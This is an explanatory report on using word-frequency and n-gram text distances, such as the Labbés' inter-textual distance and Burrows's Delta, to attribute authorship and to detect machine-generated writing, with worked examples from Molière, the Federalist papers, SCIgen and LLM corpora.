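# Text distances for detecting machine-generated writing: word frequencies and longer matches

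## The basic ideas: text distances and machine-generated writing

A text distance is a number that measures how different two texts are, computed from the words or word sequences they contain. Identical texts have a distance of 0, and the distance grows as the texts differ more in which words they use or how often they use them. Scholars developed such measures to work out who wrote disputed plays and essays. Computer scientists later applied them to machine-generated text, reasoning that a program, like a writer, has a recognisable pattern in its choice of words.

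Publishers and journal editors use text distances to screen for computer-generated papers. Springer, for instance, released an open-source detector called SciDetect in 2015, according to MIT News' *How three MIT students fooled the world of scientific journals*. Researchers use text distances to attribute anonymous texts and to find fakes in the published literature, and teachers can use them to check whether an essay resembles a known source or the output of a known program.

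### Tokens, types and n-grams

The methods in this report start with counting. A token is a single occurrence of a word in a text, and a type is a distinct word, however often it occurs. "The cat saw the dog" has five tokens but four types, because "the" occurs twice. Long texts have far more tokens than types. In *Inter-Textual Distance and Authorship Attribution*, Labbé and Labbé (2001) count half a million tokens in *Les Misérables* but fewer than 10,000 types, after grouping the inflected forms of each word under its dictionary entry.

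A frequency list gives each type with its number of tokens. For the sentence about the cat, the list is "the" 2, "cat" 1, "saw" 1, "dog" 1. For longer texts, rates are easier to work with. Labbé, Labbé and Portet report in *Detection of computer generated papers in scientific literature* that Tony Blair, as British prime minister, used the noun "people" 9,246 times in 1,524,071 words of speeches, or about six times per thousand words.

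Now compare the first sentence with a second one, "The dog saw the bird". Both contain "the" twice, "saw" once and "dog" once, so four of the five tokens in each match. Only "cat" and "bird" are unmatched, which is one token in five in each sentence, so the distance is 0.2. A distance of 1 means that two texts share no words, and 0.4 means that they have 60% of their tokens in common. The formulas for full-length texts apply the same matching on a larger scale.

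Distances based on single-word frequencies ignore word order, so "The cat saw the dog" and "The dog saw the cat" are at distance 0. To capture order, an analyst counts n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words. "The cat saw the dog" contains four 2-grams, two of which ("saw the" and "the dog") also appear in "The dog saw the bird". It contains three 3-grams, or trigrams, none of which appear in that sentence. The two sentences are therefore 0.2 apart by single words, 0.5 apart by 2-grams and 1 apart by 3-grams. The choice of n matters for detection because a program can use the same words as people but phrase things differently.

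### From disputed authors to generators

The classic attribution problem concerns the *Federalist* papers, 77 essays that Alexander Hamilton, John Jay and James Madison published anonymously in 1787 and 1788 to persuade New York to ratify the US Constitution. Hamilton and Madison left conflicting claims to 12 of them. Their styles are hard to tell apart, and even their average sentence lengths nearly match, at 34.55 words in Hamilton's undisputed papers and 34.59 in Madison's. Mosteller and Wallace (1963), in *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, found that the two men used filler words at different rates. Hamilton wrote "upon" about three times per thousand words and Madison about once in six thousand. Words like "war" were useless or misleading because their rates depend on the topic. For both men, the rate of "war" ranged from zero in some papers to more than 14 per thousand words in others.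 The rates of filler words vary much less with topic. Mosteller and Wallace concluded that Madison wrote all 12 disputed papers.

Labbé and Labbé used the whole frequency list instead of selecting and weighting words. They calculated a single distance between any two texts and calibrated it on collections totalling about ten million tokens. Two texts of the same kind on similar topics almost never came closer than 0.20 unless one person had written both. Above 0.25, either the authors probably differed or the genres and topics were too different to compare. Dominique Labbé later ran a blind test on English texts in *Experiments on authorship attribution by intertextual distance in English* (2007) and judged the method useful for attribution there too.

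The best-known and most contested application is Labbé and Labbé's comparison of Molière's plays with those of his older contemporary Pierre Corneille. Two comedies that Corneille wrote in the 1640s, *Le Menteur* and its sequel, grouped with Molière's verse plays, and Labbé and Labbé inferred that Corneille had probably written those as well. The distances only weakly supported this conclusion. The closest of Molière's plays was 0.205 from *Le Menteur*, just outside their own limit for a sure attribution, and they conceded that Molière, who directed and acted in Corneille's plays, might have absorbed his language. Florian Cafiero and Jean-Baptiste Camps applied attribution techniques to the same question and reached the opposite conclusion, as described in a report on their work, *Molière most likely did write his own plays* (2019). Texts can also be close for reasons other than authorship,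 and Labbé and colleagues rank genre as a stronger influence than authorship, and subject and period as weaker ones.

Detecting machine-generated text in this way also assumes that a generator's habits are as stable as an author's. This holds very well for SCIgen, a 2005 program that writes nonsense computer-science papers. Labbé and colleagues found an average of 1,539 types per 10,000 tokens in SCIgen text, against 2,178 in human computer-science papers. SCIgen's sentences were also shorter, at 13.7 words against 17.3. They concluded that the program's papers resemble the work of one author who always writes on the same subject in the same situation.

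An analyst can then ask whether a suspicious text is close to the known output of a generator, and whether it is unlike comparable human writing. Both questions require a reference collection of texts known to be written by humans or machines, but the collection differs between the two questions, and so does the strength of the evidence.

Measuring how close a text is to a generator's output requires samples of that output. A very small distance to SCIgen's output is strong evidence that SCIgen wrote the text, since hardly anyone writes like SCIgen by accident. A large distance rules out SCIgen but no other generator. Measuring how much a text differs from human writing requires enough human texts of the same genre, but no guess about which program wrote it. However, human writing can also be unusual. Fahrenberg, Biondi and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring Global Similarity between Texts*,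 compared 42 genuine computer-science papers and found three that stood out from the others: a non-technical position paper and two papers about applications in medicine and communication.

### How generators produce text

**Hand-written grammars.** Three MIT students, Jeremy Stribling, Dan Aguayo and Max Krohn, wrote SCIgen in a week or two to embarrass conferences with low standards, and one of its papers got into such a conference in 2005. On MIT CSAIL's *SCIgen* page they give their aim as amusement rather than coherence. The program works from a context-free grammar, a set of rules that each replace a placeholder with words, with further placeholders, or with a mixture. Nguyen and Labbé, in *Detecting Automatically Generated Sentences with Grammatical Structure Similarity*, print one of the simpler rules, which amounts to this:

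> The implications of ADJECTIVE NOUN have been far-reaching and pervasive.

The list for ADJECTIVE includes "relational", "ubiquitous" and "fuzzy", and the list for NOUN includes "theory", "algorithms" and "methodologies". The program draws one entry from each list at random, which yields sentences such as these two:

- The implications of ubiquitous algorithms have been far-reaching and pervasive.
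- The implications of fuzzy methodologies have been far-reaching and pervasive.

The rule fixes eight of the ten words in each sentence, so any two sentences it generates are at most 0.2 apart, whichever words are drawn for the other two.

Other rules are nested. One produces "a novel SYSTEM for the ACT", where ACT may become "understanding of THING" and THING may become "compilers" or "virtual machines". Nate Eldredge, who adapted SCIgen to mathematics as Mathgen, describes the procedure on the site That's Mathematics as filling the blanks in a template with elements that may contain blanks of their own. Nesting makes many more sentences possible, but many sentences still repeat. Nguyen and Labbé examined 320 papers from SCIgen, Mathgen and two related programs, one for physics and one for grant proposals. The papers contained about 45,500 sentences, of which only 33,200 were distinct.

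A Markov chain generator picks each next word from those that followed the last few words in a training text, without using grammar rules. Suppose the program is trained on Blair's speeches, looks back two words, and has just written "majority of". Labbé and colleagues found that pair 246 times in the speeches, followed by "people" 69 times. The program therefore writes "people" with a probability of 69/246, or about 0.28, and otherwise writes one of the other words that followed the pair, in proportion to their counts. If it writes "people", it then looks up the words that followed "of people".

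Fahrenberg and colleagues trained a generator with a memory of three words on 248,000 words from genuine computer-science papers. A longer memory gives smoother prose but also more copying, because when a three-word phrase occurs only once in the training text, only one word can follow it. With a short memory, the text soon stops making sense. A generator trained on Barack Obama's State of the Union addresses produced "God bless the mission at war and faith in america's open to things". A human reader sees at once that this is gibberish, but counting single words does not reveal it, because the words and their frequencies are Obama's own. When Labbé and colleagues computed the distances, the two generated speeches were grouped with the five real ones.

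Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, also build a text piece by piece, choosing each word or part of a word based on the text before it. A Markov chain looks up the probabilities for the next piece in a table of counts, which has no entry for a phrase that never occurred in the training text. A language model computes them with a neural network trained on an enormous body of text to predict the next piece. The network can therefore continue a passage that nobody has written before, and it can take thousands of preceding words into account. Developers usually train it further on examples of good answers and on ratings of answers. The output is grammatical and coherent, with no fixed frames to recognise.

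Prediction of this kind captures style. In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained eight small models from scratch, each on the books of one author. Each model predicted unseen text by that author better than text by the others. But a commercial model has learned from millions of writers, and a user can ask it for any genre or tone, so it is much less obvious that it has one style of its own.

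The evidence so far suggests that language models leave persistent traces in their writing. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) found clear differences in vocabulary between models given the same instruction. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), classifiers trained on model output identified the model behind a text with very high accuracy. Asking a model to imitate a particular person mostly fails to remove these traces. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) asked six models that were current in January 2026 to mimic 100 individual writers of product reviews. For most models, the imitations differed clearly from the human reviews. Gemini 3 Pro came closest, but largely by copying sentences and phrases from the samples it had received. Both the classifiers and the comparison with the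 reviewers relied on learned representations of text, which capture far more than word counts do. These results show that language models have habits, but not whether a simple word distance is sensitive enough to detect them.

### Distance tables, neighbours and trees

A single distance is hard to interpret without others to compare it with, so analysts compute the distance between every pair of texts and arrange the results in a table. Fifty texts make 1,225 pairs. Here are Labbé and Labbé's figures for five of Molière's plays, the first three in verse and the last two in prose.

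| | Tartuffe | Le Misanthrope | Les Femmes savantes | Dom Juan | L'Avare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tartuffe** | 0 | 0.167 | 0.170 | 0.199 | 0.199 |
| **Le Misanthrope** | 0.167 | 0 | 0.173 | 0.204 | 0.210 |
| **Les Femmes savantes** | 0.170 | 0.173 | 0 | 0.219 | 0.214 |
| **Dom Juan** | 0.199 | 0.204 | 0.219 | 0 | 0.170 |
| **L'Avare** | 0.199 | 0.210 | 0.214 | 0.170 | 0 |

Each row lists one play's distances to all the others, with a zero where the play is compared with itself. The table is symmetric across the diagonal because the distance between two plays, such as *Tartuffe* and *Dom Juan*, is the same in both directions.

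The nearest neighbour of a questioned text is the reference text at the smallest distance from it. If *L'Avare* were the questioned text, its nearest neighbour would be *Dom Juan*, at a distance of 0.170. The simplest way to classify a text is to give it the origin of its nearest neighbour, so a text closest to a SCIgen paper is classified as SCIgen. But every text has a nearest neighbour, even one that resembles nothing in the collection, so the classification must also take the distance into account.

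Hierarchical clustering uses the whole table. The procedure joins the two closest texts into a group, replaces their separate distances to every other text with the average, and repeats until one group is left. In the table above, *Tartuffe* and *Le Misanthrope* join first, at 0.167. *Dom Juan* and *L'Avare* join next, at 0.170. *Les Femmes savantes* then joins the first pair, at an average distance of 0.172. The last step joins this verse group to the prose group, at an average distance of 0.208. Since Molière is the accepted author of all five, the split reflects verse and prose rather than authorship.

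A tree diagram, or dendrogram, shows these steps. Each text is the tip of a branch, and two branches meet at the height of the distance at which the procedure joined them. The order of the tips is largely arbitrary, so two texts can be side by side in the drawing and still have a large distance between them. To compare them, one follows their branches up to the point where they meet. Cutting the tree at a chosen height divides the texts into groups. A cut at 0.19 separates Molière's verse from his prose, while a cut at 0.21 leaves all five plays together. When Fahrenberg and colleagues drew such a tree for their 42 genuine papers and eight generated ones, the eight generated papers shared a branch. However, the procedure produces branches from any set of texts, even one with no machine-written text, so an analyst can call a branch machine-made only if it contains texts already known to come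 from a machine.

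## Preparing the texts and choosing a reference collection

A text distance depends on every token in the files, including page headers, reference lists and scanning errors. Before counting anything, an analyst has to clean all the texts in the same way and choose which texts to compare the questioned one with. Mistakes at either stage can make a group of human-written texts look machine-made, or hide a group that is machine-made.

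### From file to plain text

Most questioned papers arrive as PDF files, which record where characters go on the page. A conversion program has to rebuild the words from those positions, and it sometimes fails. In a second experiment, Fahrenberg and colleagues compared 97 papers from arXiv, a public repository of research papers, with 50 papers from SCIgen and 50 from their Markov chain generator. Two of the arXiv papers formed their own cluster between the two groups of generated papers. Their converted text contained only strings such as "AOUOO OO AOO EU OO OU AO".

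In the trees based on average distances, the two garbled papers were at distance 1 from everything else. Two readable English texts should never be that far apart, since both contain "the" and "of". In the first experiment, no two papers, real or generated, were more than 0.58 apart by single words. A distance near 1 between texts in the same language suggests a broken file. Partial failures are harder to notice. If the converter leaves "distribution" split across a line break, the frequency list counts two fragments instead of the word.

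Shared material causes the opposite error, making texts look more alike than they are. Cyril Labbé invented a computer scientist named Ike Antkare and used SCIgen to generate 100 papers under that name. Each paper cites the other 99, so they all have the same bibliography. Fahrenberg and colleagues removed the bibliographies before using four of these papers. Suppose two such papers each have 2,000 words of body text and are 0.30 apart, so each has 600 unmatched words. Adding an identical 1,000-word bibliography to both raises their length to 3,000 words but adds no unmatched words, so the distance falls to 0.20. Copyright notices and running heads have the same effect on a smaller scale.

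Literary texts need similar pruning. For *Une expérience d'attribution d'auteur*, Labbé (2017) assembled 200 extracts of 10,000 words from 68 French novels by 31 authors. Labbé left out prefaces, footnotes, long historical digressions and passages with more than 1% foreign words, slang or jargon. Such words can raise the distance between texts so much that subject affects it more than authorship does. This rule excluded Balzac's *Le Cousin Pons* because it spells out one character's German accent. One Jules Verne extract containing a good deal of English remained, and Labbé later wrote that it should have been excluded too.

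### What counts as a word

A program counts "The" and "the" as different types unless the analyst converts both to lower case. Labbé and Labbé estimated the effect of skipping this step when comparing verse with prose. Every line of verse begins with a capital and has six to ten words, so about one token in eight has a capital that it would usually lack in prose. This alone creates a distance of about 0.125, more than half of their 0.20 limit for a sure attribution. A chatbot's answer laid out as a list of short items, each beginning with a capital, would differ from continuous prose for the same reason.

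The analyst also needs a rule for which items to keep. Fahrenberg and colleagues dropped every item containing a non-letter character and every one-letter word. Under this rule, "a 3-layer network with n = 5 units" becomes "network with units". The rule removes formulas and symbols, but it also deletes "a", one of the most common words in English. It can also create word sequences that are not in the original text, such as "with units", which affects any method that counts n-grams.

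Counting punctuation substantially increases the number of tokens in a text. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025) describes two large collections of machine-written text. One set of GPT-4o texts in the English collection has 600,341 words, but 704,233 tokens (about 17% more) when punctuation and unclassified items are included. Whether to count punctuation has also been disputed. Viprey and Ledoux (2006), in *About Labbé's "Intertextual Distance"*, criticised the Labbés' method and reported a distance of 0.507 between two short stories by Maupassant. In the margins of one copy, an annotator defending the Labbés objected that the critics had counted punctuation marks as words, and challenged readers to reproduce the figure.

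Variant spellings split one word into several types. The most frequent noun in the French novels Labbé studied is "monsieur", but the texts mostly abbreviate it to "M.", which can also stand for Marcel, Marie or a million. An automatic count would find hardly any "monsieur" and would mistake the full stop in "M." for the end of a sentence. Labbé estimates that such variants affect more than one word in ten in any French text. In English, "don't" with a straight apostrophe and "don't" with a curly one count as two types, so an analyst has to convert one into the other.

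### Merging inflected forms

Lemmatisation replaces each word with its dictionary entry, so "works" and "worked" both count as "work". Without lemmatisation, "the method works" and "the methods work" share one word in three and are 0.67 apart. With it, the distance is 0. Lemmatisation can also separate words that are spelled the same. In French, "est" can mean "is" or "east", and Labbé distinguishes them by labelling each occurrence with its dictionary entry and part of speech.

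Viprey and Ledoux found that lemmatisation changed the distances between plays in the Labbés' own collection of Corneille and Molière by 0.025 to 0.07, and by 0.042 on average. For two novels, Flaubert's *Madame Bovary* and Maupassant's *Une vie*, it reduced the distance from 0.223 to 0.197, which put two different authors below the Labbés' limit for a sure attribution. Labbé's 2017 collection includes extracts from both novels, and no two authors in it came closer than about 0.25. The two results do not directly contradict each other, because Labbé's collection used 10,000-word extracts rather than whole novels.

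Both sides agree that distances are comparable only if everyone prepares the texts in the same way. Viprey and Ledoux doubt that researchers will ever agree on a standard, and they think it excessive to require lemmatisation for tests on thousands of texts. Fahrenberg and colleagues screened English papers without it and mentioned it as a possible improvement. Either choice works, but a threshold set on lemmatised texts does not apply to raw ones, because the average shift of 0.042 is nearly as large as the gap between the Labbés' two limits, 0.20 and 0.25.

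### Matching the human texts

The earlier ranking of factors that affect the distance between texts put genre first, followed by author, subject and period. In 2017 Labbé moved period above subject because other experiments had shown that a gap of more than ten years usually affects the distance more than a change of subject.

Every text in the 2017 collection is a novel, so genre is roughly constant and the effects of author, subject and period can be roughly measured. Extracts from the same book were 0.258 apart on average. Extracts from different books by the same author were 0.322 apart, about a quarter more, which Labbé attributes to subject and period together. Extracts by different authors were 0.371 apart, a further 15%, which Labbé attributes to the author. The 15% may overstate the author's effect, because novels by different authors probably also differ more in date and subject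 than novels by one author.

Authorship therefore affects distance more than subject or period does alone, but less than the two combined. All 200 extracts still had another extract by the same author as their nearest neighbour, but each author had at least two extracts in the collection, often from the same book. Without such a close match, the comparison can go badly wrong. Lamartine published *Graziella* and *Geneviève* two years apart, yet the distance between extracts from the two books reached 0.463, well above the average for different authors. Labbé could not say whether Lamartine was unusually versatile or had an unknown collaborator.

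For detection, the generator takes the place of the author, and the human reference texts must match the questioned text in everything else. Whoever wrote them, a conference paper will seem unusual among newspaper articles, and a French paper will be far from every text in an English collection. Even a collection in a single genre can be too mixed. In the first experiment by Fahrenberg and colleagues, the generated papers stood out from genuine papers that nearly all came from one branch of theoretical computer science. When the researchers used the 97 arXiv papers, which ranged from robotics to computational geometry, the trees based on average distances became inconclusive. Their explanation is that the variety among the human papers hid the difference between human and machine.

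The reference texts should be about as recent as the questioned text. This is hard to arrange when the suspected source is a language model, because recent texts may themselves be partly machine-written. Milička and colleagues chose BE21, a collection of modern British English that Paul Baker compiled, partly because it is old enough that humans probably wrote all of it. An analyst with an essay from 2026 has to use either an older collection, whose vocabulary will differ somewhat, or recent texts written under supervision, such as examination scripts.

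### Building the machine side

The machine-written part of the collection needs samples from every suspected generator. SCIgen samples are easy to get because anyone can run the program; Fahrenberg and colleagues generated 50 papers with it and controlled their length. They compared the output of their Markov chain generator with the 97 arXiv papers, not with the 42 papers they had trained it on. This avoids a bias, since a Markov chain text is bound to be close to its training text.

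A language model's output depends on the request. If the people wrote about Roman history and the model wrote about marketing, the distance will mostly measure the difference in subject. The analyst should therefore give the model the same tasks as the people, for example the same essay question.

Milička and colleagues split each human text in two, gave the first 500 words to a model and asked it to continue in the same manner and style. The rest of the human text, about 1,500 words in English, serves as the human counterpart to the continuation. Thirteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek wrote the continuations. The English collection, AI Brown, covers the many genres of BE21. The Czech one, AI Koditex, uses a similar human collection, from which the researchers took only written texts, one sample per source. They left out translations because a machine could have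 produced some of them.

| | AI Brown | AI Koditex |
|---|---|---|
| **Language** | English | Czech |
| **Human source** | BE21 | Koditex |
| **Human samples** | 500 | 676 |
| **Sets of machine texts** | 32 | 28 |
| **Machine tokens, with punctuation** | 27 million | 21.5 million |

There are more sets than models because most models wrote at two temperatures. Temperature controls how random the choice of the next word is. At 0 the model always takes the most probable word, and at 1 it draws according to its own probabilities. In almost every case, the vocabulary was at least as varied at 1 as at 0. Some models repeated the same sentence or paragraph at 0 and tended to drift from the topic at 1. Since an analyst rarely knows the temperature used for a suspicious text, the reference collection should include texts written at several temperatures.

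Models often began with a remark such as "Certainly! Here is a continuation in a similar style", and some refused the task. Milička and colleagues removed these remarks and refusals, then dropped samples that had become too short. The remarks would have made the machine texts look more alike, much as the Antkare bibliography would have, and anyone passing off the text as their own would delete them.

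With genre and subject matched, the remaining differences are easier to trace to the generators. The phrase "a testament to the" occurs 163 times per million tokens in AI Brown and never in BE21. But the collection has limits as a reference for everyday cheating, because few students give a chatbot 500 words of polished human prose to imitate, and a model may write more like a person when it receives such a sample. The newest model in the collection is GPT-4.5, from February 2025. An analyst who suspects a later model has to generate new samples, and can use the scripts that Milička and colleagues have published. Samples also have to be collected while a model is still available. The researchers missed the original GPT-3 and believe it is probably lost.

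### Errors in the collection

Some errors remain after any cleaning, and Eder tested how much they matter in *Mind your corpus*. The study, first presented in 2012, used novels and other prose in English, German, Polish and Latin. Eder damaged each collection a little more in each of 100 rounds and checked whether Burrows's Delta, the average difference in the standardised frequencies of the most frequent words, still identified who wrote each text. Each round included 30 tests, using word lists that ranged from the 100 to the 3,000 most frequent words.

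Eder first replaced letters at random, as a poor scan might. Accuracy usually held up well with lists of up to 500 words, in some cases even with 20% of the letters wrong, but fell steeply with longer lists. The most frequent words are short and so more likely to escape damage. If each letter has a 10% chance of being wrong, "the" stays intact 73% of the time and "algorithm" only 39%. Eder warned against taking comfort from this, because short lists were less accurate than long ones before any letters were replaced.

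Next, Eder added random noise to the word frequencies to imitate editors' changes and variant spellings. This time accuracy fell with short word lists, while the longest lists withstood even strong noise. In a third test, Eder replaced words with others drawn from the whole collection to imitate borrowing between authors. Accuracy declined gradually in the three modern languages, and in Latin it remained good with 40% of the words replaced.

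These results apply to collections in which every text is about equally damaged. Eder did not test a clean collection with a few bad texts, which is more common in detection. For example, the questioned paper may be a scan while the machine samples are clean text from the model. If 2% of the letters in a scan are wrong, about one five-letter word in ten contains an error, so the scan is roughly 0.10 away from a clean copy of the same text. If the human references are also scans and the machine samples are not, the distance partly reflects scanning errors.

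A single faulty text can also distort the statistics of a whole collection. In AI Koditex, one Gemini 1.5 Pro text repeated the Czech word for "against" so many times that four repeats of the word became one of the ten most frequent 4-grams in a collection of 21.5 million tokens. Mislabelled texts are harder to find than texts with faulty wording. A nearest-neighbour classifier relies on one reference text, so a single SCIgen paper mislabelled as human can cause another SCIgen paper to be classified as human.

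## Computing word-frequency distances

An analyst with clean texts and a suitable reference collection can turn word counts into distances in two main ways. The 1-gram distance, which Labbé and Labbé call the inter-textual distance, uses every word in both texts. Burrows's Delta uses only the most frequent words and gives more weight to those whose rates are normally steady. The two distances can rank the same texts differently.

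### The 1-gram distance

For two texts of equal length, the analyst lists every type that occurs in either text, subtracts its count in one text from its count in the other, and ignores the sign. The distance is the sum of these differences divided by the combined length of the texts. If a(w) and b(w) are the counts of a word w in texts A and B, and each text has N tokens, the formula is:

> D(A, B) = Σ |a(w) − b(w)| / 2N

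The Σ stands for a sum over all types, and the vertical bars remove any minus sign.

If text A is "the the the cat" and text B is "the cat cat cat", the counts of "the" are 3 and 1, and the counts of "cat" are 1 and 3. Each pair differs by 2, so the differences sum to 4. Dividing by the combined length of 8 gives a distance of 0.5. A measure that only checked which words occur would give a distance of 0, because both texts contain the same two words. Earlier measures of "lexical connection" usually worked that way, according to Labbé and Labbé.

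The formula gives the same result as matching tokens one by one, because the difference between two counts equals their sum minus twice the smaller count. Adding this up over all types gives 2N − 2M, where M is the number of matched pairs, so the distance is 1 − M/N. In the example, N is 4 and M is 2, because one "the" and one "cat" match, so the distance is again 0.5.

This is why a distance of 0.4 means that 60% of tokens are shared. Labbé and Labbé interpreted their values this way in 2001, explaining that 0.25 means three quarters of the two texts are common. In a 2013 article, however, they also describe the distance as the proportion of common words. The formula supports only the first reading, since identical texts have all their words in common but a distance of 0.

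The formula works only for texts of equal length. If the lengths differ, the analyst first has to scale down the counts of the longer text.

Since the 1-gram distance uses raw counts, common words have the largest individual effects. Suppose two texts have 10,000 words each, and "the" occurs 600 times in one and 500 times in the other. This difference adds 100/20,000, or 0.005, to the distance. A word that occurs once in one text and never in the other adds only 0.00005, but there are many such words. If 1,000 tokens in each text are words that the other text lacks, together they add 0.1, which is half of the Labbés' 0.20 limit for a sure attribution. Many of these words depend on the subject, so the distance measures topic as well as style.

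### Burrows's Delta

John Burrows, a literary scholar, introduced Delta in 2001 for cases in which an anonymous text has many possible authors. The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose the most frequent words in the whole collection. Burrows used 150.
2. Calculate the rate of each word in each text, for example 6.0% for "the".
3. Turn each rate into a z-score by subtracting the word's mean rate in the collection and dividing by its standard deviation, which measures how much the rate usually varies from text to text.
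4. For each word, take the difference between the two texts' z-scores, ignoring the sign. Delta is the average of these differences.

Here is the calculation for two texts and a list of only three words. The means and standard deviations come from an imaginary collection.

| | Text A | Text B | Mean | Standard deviation | z-score A | z-score B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **the** | 6.0% | 5.0% | 5.5% | 0.5 | +1 | −1 | 2 |
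| **of** | 3.0% | 3.2% | 3.0% | 0.4 | 0 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| **but** | 0.4% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.1 | −1 | +2 | 3 |

The differences add up to 5.5, and dividing by three gives a Delta of 1.83. "But" contributes more than "the", although the gap in "the" is more than three times as wide in percentage points. The rate of "but" normally varies by only about 0.1 points, so a gap of 0.3 is unusual. The rate of "the" varies by 0.5, so a gap of 1 point is less unusual. Without adjusting for this normal variation, a few very common words would largely determine the result.

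Burrows first tried the method on verse by 25 poets of the English Restoration. Hoover, in *Testing Burrows's 'Delta'*, reports a hard test on 32 long poems, half of them by poets outside the reference set. Delta identified the right author for 15 poems and correctly classified another 15 as the work of poets outside the set.

Two texts with the same rates for every listed word have a Delta of 0, but Delta has no upper limit. A Delta of 1.83 therefore means little until the analyst compares it with the Deltas of other texts. Suddaby and Ross (2026), in *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?*, compared the novel with the combined works of each possible author. With a list of 200 words, *Frankenstein* was 0.642 from Mary Shelley's other novels, 0.840 from those of her father, William Godwin, and 0.938 from the prose of her husband, Percy Bysshe Shelley. The gap between 0.642 and the other distances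 is evidence that she wrote it. Suddaby and Ross also removed each text of known authorship from the collection in turn and used Delta to identify its author. This was right 96% of the time, and the one error was attributing a novel by Thomas Love Peacock to Walter Scott.

### All words or only the frequent ones

The most common words in any language are mostly function words, such as articles, prepositions, conjunctions and pronouns. They include the filler words that worked well for Mosteller and Wallace because their rates vary little with topic. An analyst who uses only a short list of these words discards most of the vocabulary and loses the fixed scale of the 1-gram distance. Savoy (2023), in *Le théâtre français du XVIIe siècle*, notes that the length of the word list varies between applications of Delta, so nobody can calibrate Delta values as the Labbés did theirs.

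Savoy used both measures on 20 French verse comedies that appeared under the names of nine authors between 1651 and 1709. By the 1-gram distance, 13 of the plays were less than 0.2 from at least one play by a different author. Since shared themes could produce low distances, Savoy also ran Delta on those 13 plays with a list of 200 words, but it did not separate the authors either.

Savoy concluded that the name on the cover does not reliably show who wrote these comedies, and that their styles are too close for a confident attribution. The plays may also be alike because of their genre, since all are comedies in twelve-syllable rhymed verse. Shared themes are a less likely explanation when the function words agree too, but a shared form can affect function words as much as any others. A group of suspiciously similar conference abstracts may likewise be alike because of their genre.

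A list of frequent words can include words that depend on the subject. In a novel, the hero's name may be among the 200 most common words. Hoover tested several ways of cleaning the list on 42 American novels. The reference set contained one novel by each of 22 authors, and the task was to use Delta to match 20 other novels to these authors. Removing words with more than 70% of their occurrences in a single text improved accuracy greatly, and only lists cleaned in this way gave 19 correct answers out of 20. Removing personal pronouns also helped, but removing contractions such as "don't" made the results worse.

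Suddaby and Ross also removed pronouns, and they tried a filter called culling, which kept only words found in at least 70% of the texts. This rule differs from Hoover's, which also uses a 70% threshold. For example, in a reference collection of computer-science papers, "kernel" could occur once in most papers and 500 times in one. Culling would keep it, but Hoover's rule would remove it.

### How many words to use

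Burrows found that Delta became less accurate as the list shrank from 150 words to 40. Researchers have since used much longer lists. Rybicki and Eder (2010), in *Deeper Delta Across Genres and Languages*, asked whether the most frequent words are necessary at all. By then, Burrows had divided the frequency list into three regions, using Delta for the most frequent words and a separate measure, Iota, for the rarest.

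The length of the list changes the value of Delta as well as its accuracy. Savoy (2026), in *Is Luke the Author of a Gospel and the Acts*, calculated the distance between the Gospel of Luke and the Acts of the Apostles, which are traditionally attributed to the same author. The calculation used a small collection of Greek New Testament books, first with and then without the gospels of Matthew and Mark.

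| Words in the list | Acts to Luke, with Matthew and Mark | Acts to Luke, without them |
|---|---|---|
| **50** | 0.654 | 0.604 |
| **100** | 0.690 | 0.681 |
| **200** | 0.724 | 0.699 |
| **400** | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| **800** | 0.794 | 0.756 |

Delta rises with every step in the first column of distances. An analyst who took 0.70 as the limit for common authorship would accept the pair with a 100-word list and reject it with a 200-word list. An analyst who changes the list length therefore has to set the limit again.

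The best length for the word list depends on the texts. In tests on whole novels in English, German and French, Burrows's Delta usually worked best with 1,000 to 1,500 words and became erratic beyond that, probably because the frequencies of words further down the list depend more on the plot than on the author. Those novels averaged between 99,000 and 157,000 tokens. A word with a rate of 0.02% occurs about 30 times in a novel of 157,000 tokens but perhaps once, or not at all, in a paper of 4,000 words, where its measured rate is mostly chance. Short texts therefore need shorter lists. Shorter lists also help with scanning errors, which Eder found that lists of up to 500 words withstood better.

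It is sensible to repeat the calculation with several lengths and check whether the nearest neighbour stays the same. For *Frankenstein*, Mary Shelley was the nearest neighbour with 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 words.

### Why Delta depends on the collection

The 1-gram distance between two texts depends only on those texts. Delta also depends on the rest of the collection, which supplies the word list, the means and the standard deviations. Stein and Argamon showed in *A Mathematical Explanation of Burrows's Delta* that the mean cancels out when one z-score is subtracted from another, leaving the gap between the two rates divided by the standard deviation. For "but" in the worked example, this is 0.3/0.1, or 3, as before. Once the word list is fixed, the other texts therefore affect Delta only through the standard deviations.

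Machine-written texts in a collection can reduce the weight Delta gives to the words that distinguish them from human writing. Suppose the imaginary collection in the worked example is entirely human, and the analyst adds an equal number of texts from a generator that uses "but" at an average rate of 0.2% instead of 0.5%, with the same standard deviation of 0.1 points. The standard deviation of "but" in the enlarged collection rises to about 0.18. The gap of 0.3 points between texts A and B is now 1.66 standard deviations instead of 3, and if the other two words are unaffected, Delta falls from 1.83 to 1.39. The analyst can avoid this by calculating the standard deviations from the human texts alone and keeping them fixed.

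Orekhov (2024), in *Does Burrows' Delta really confirm that Rowling and Galbraith are the same author?*, measured how the choice of collection changes the distance between the same two texts, using a case where the author is known. J. K. Rowling published the detective novel *The Cuckoo's Calling* in 2013 as Robert Galbraith and confirmed her authorship the same year. Orekhov added the book and seven Harry Potter novels to two collections, one of recent detective novels by other writers and one of recent fantasy. The distance between *The Cuckoo's Calling* and *Harry Potter and the Chamber of Secrets* was 0.8599 in the detective collection and 1.0606 in the fantasy collection.

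The order of the neighbours changed too. Among the fantasy novels, all seven Harry Potter books were closer to *The Cuckoo's Calling* than any book by another author, the nearest of which was at a distance of 1.1982. Among the detective novels, the closest book was still a Harry Potter novel, at 0.8256, but Stuart Turton's *The Devil and the Dark Water*, at 0.8938, was closer than *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, at 0.9396. The detective collection separates the authors less clearly but is probably the fairer test, because a crime novel is bound to look different from other authors' fantasy.

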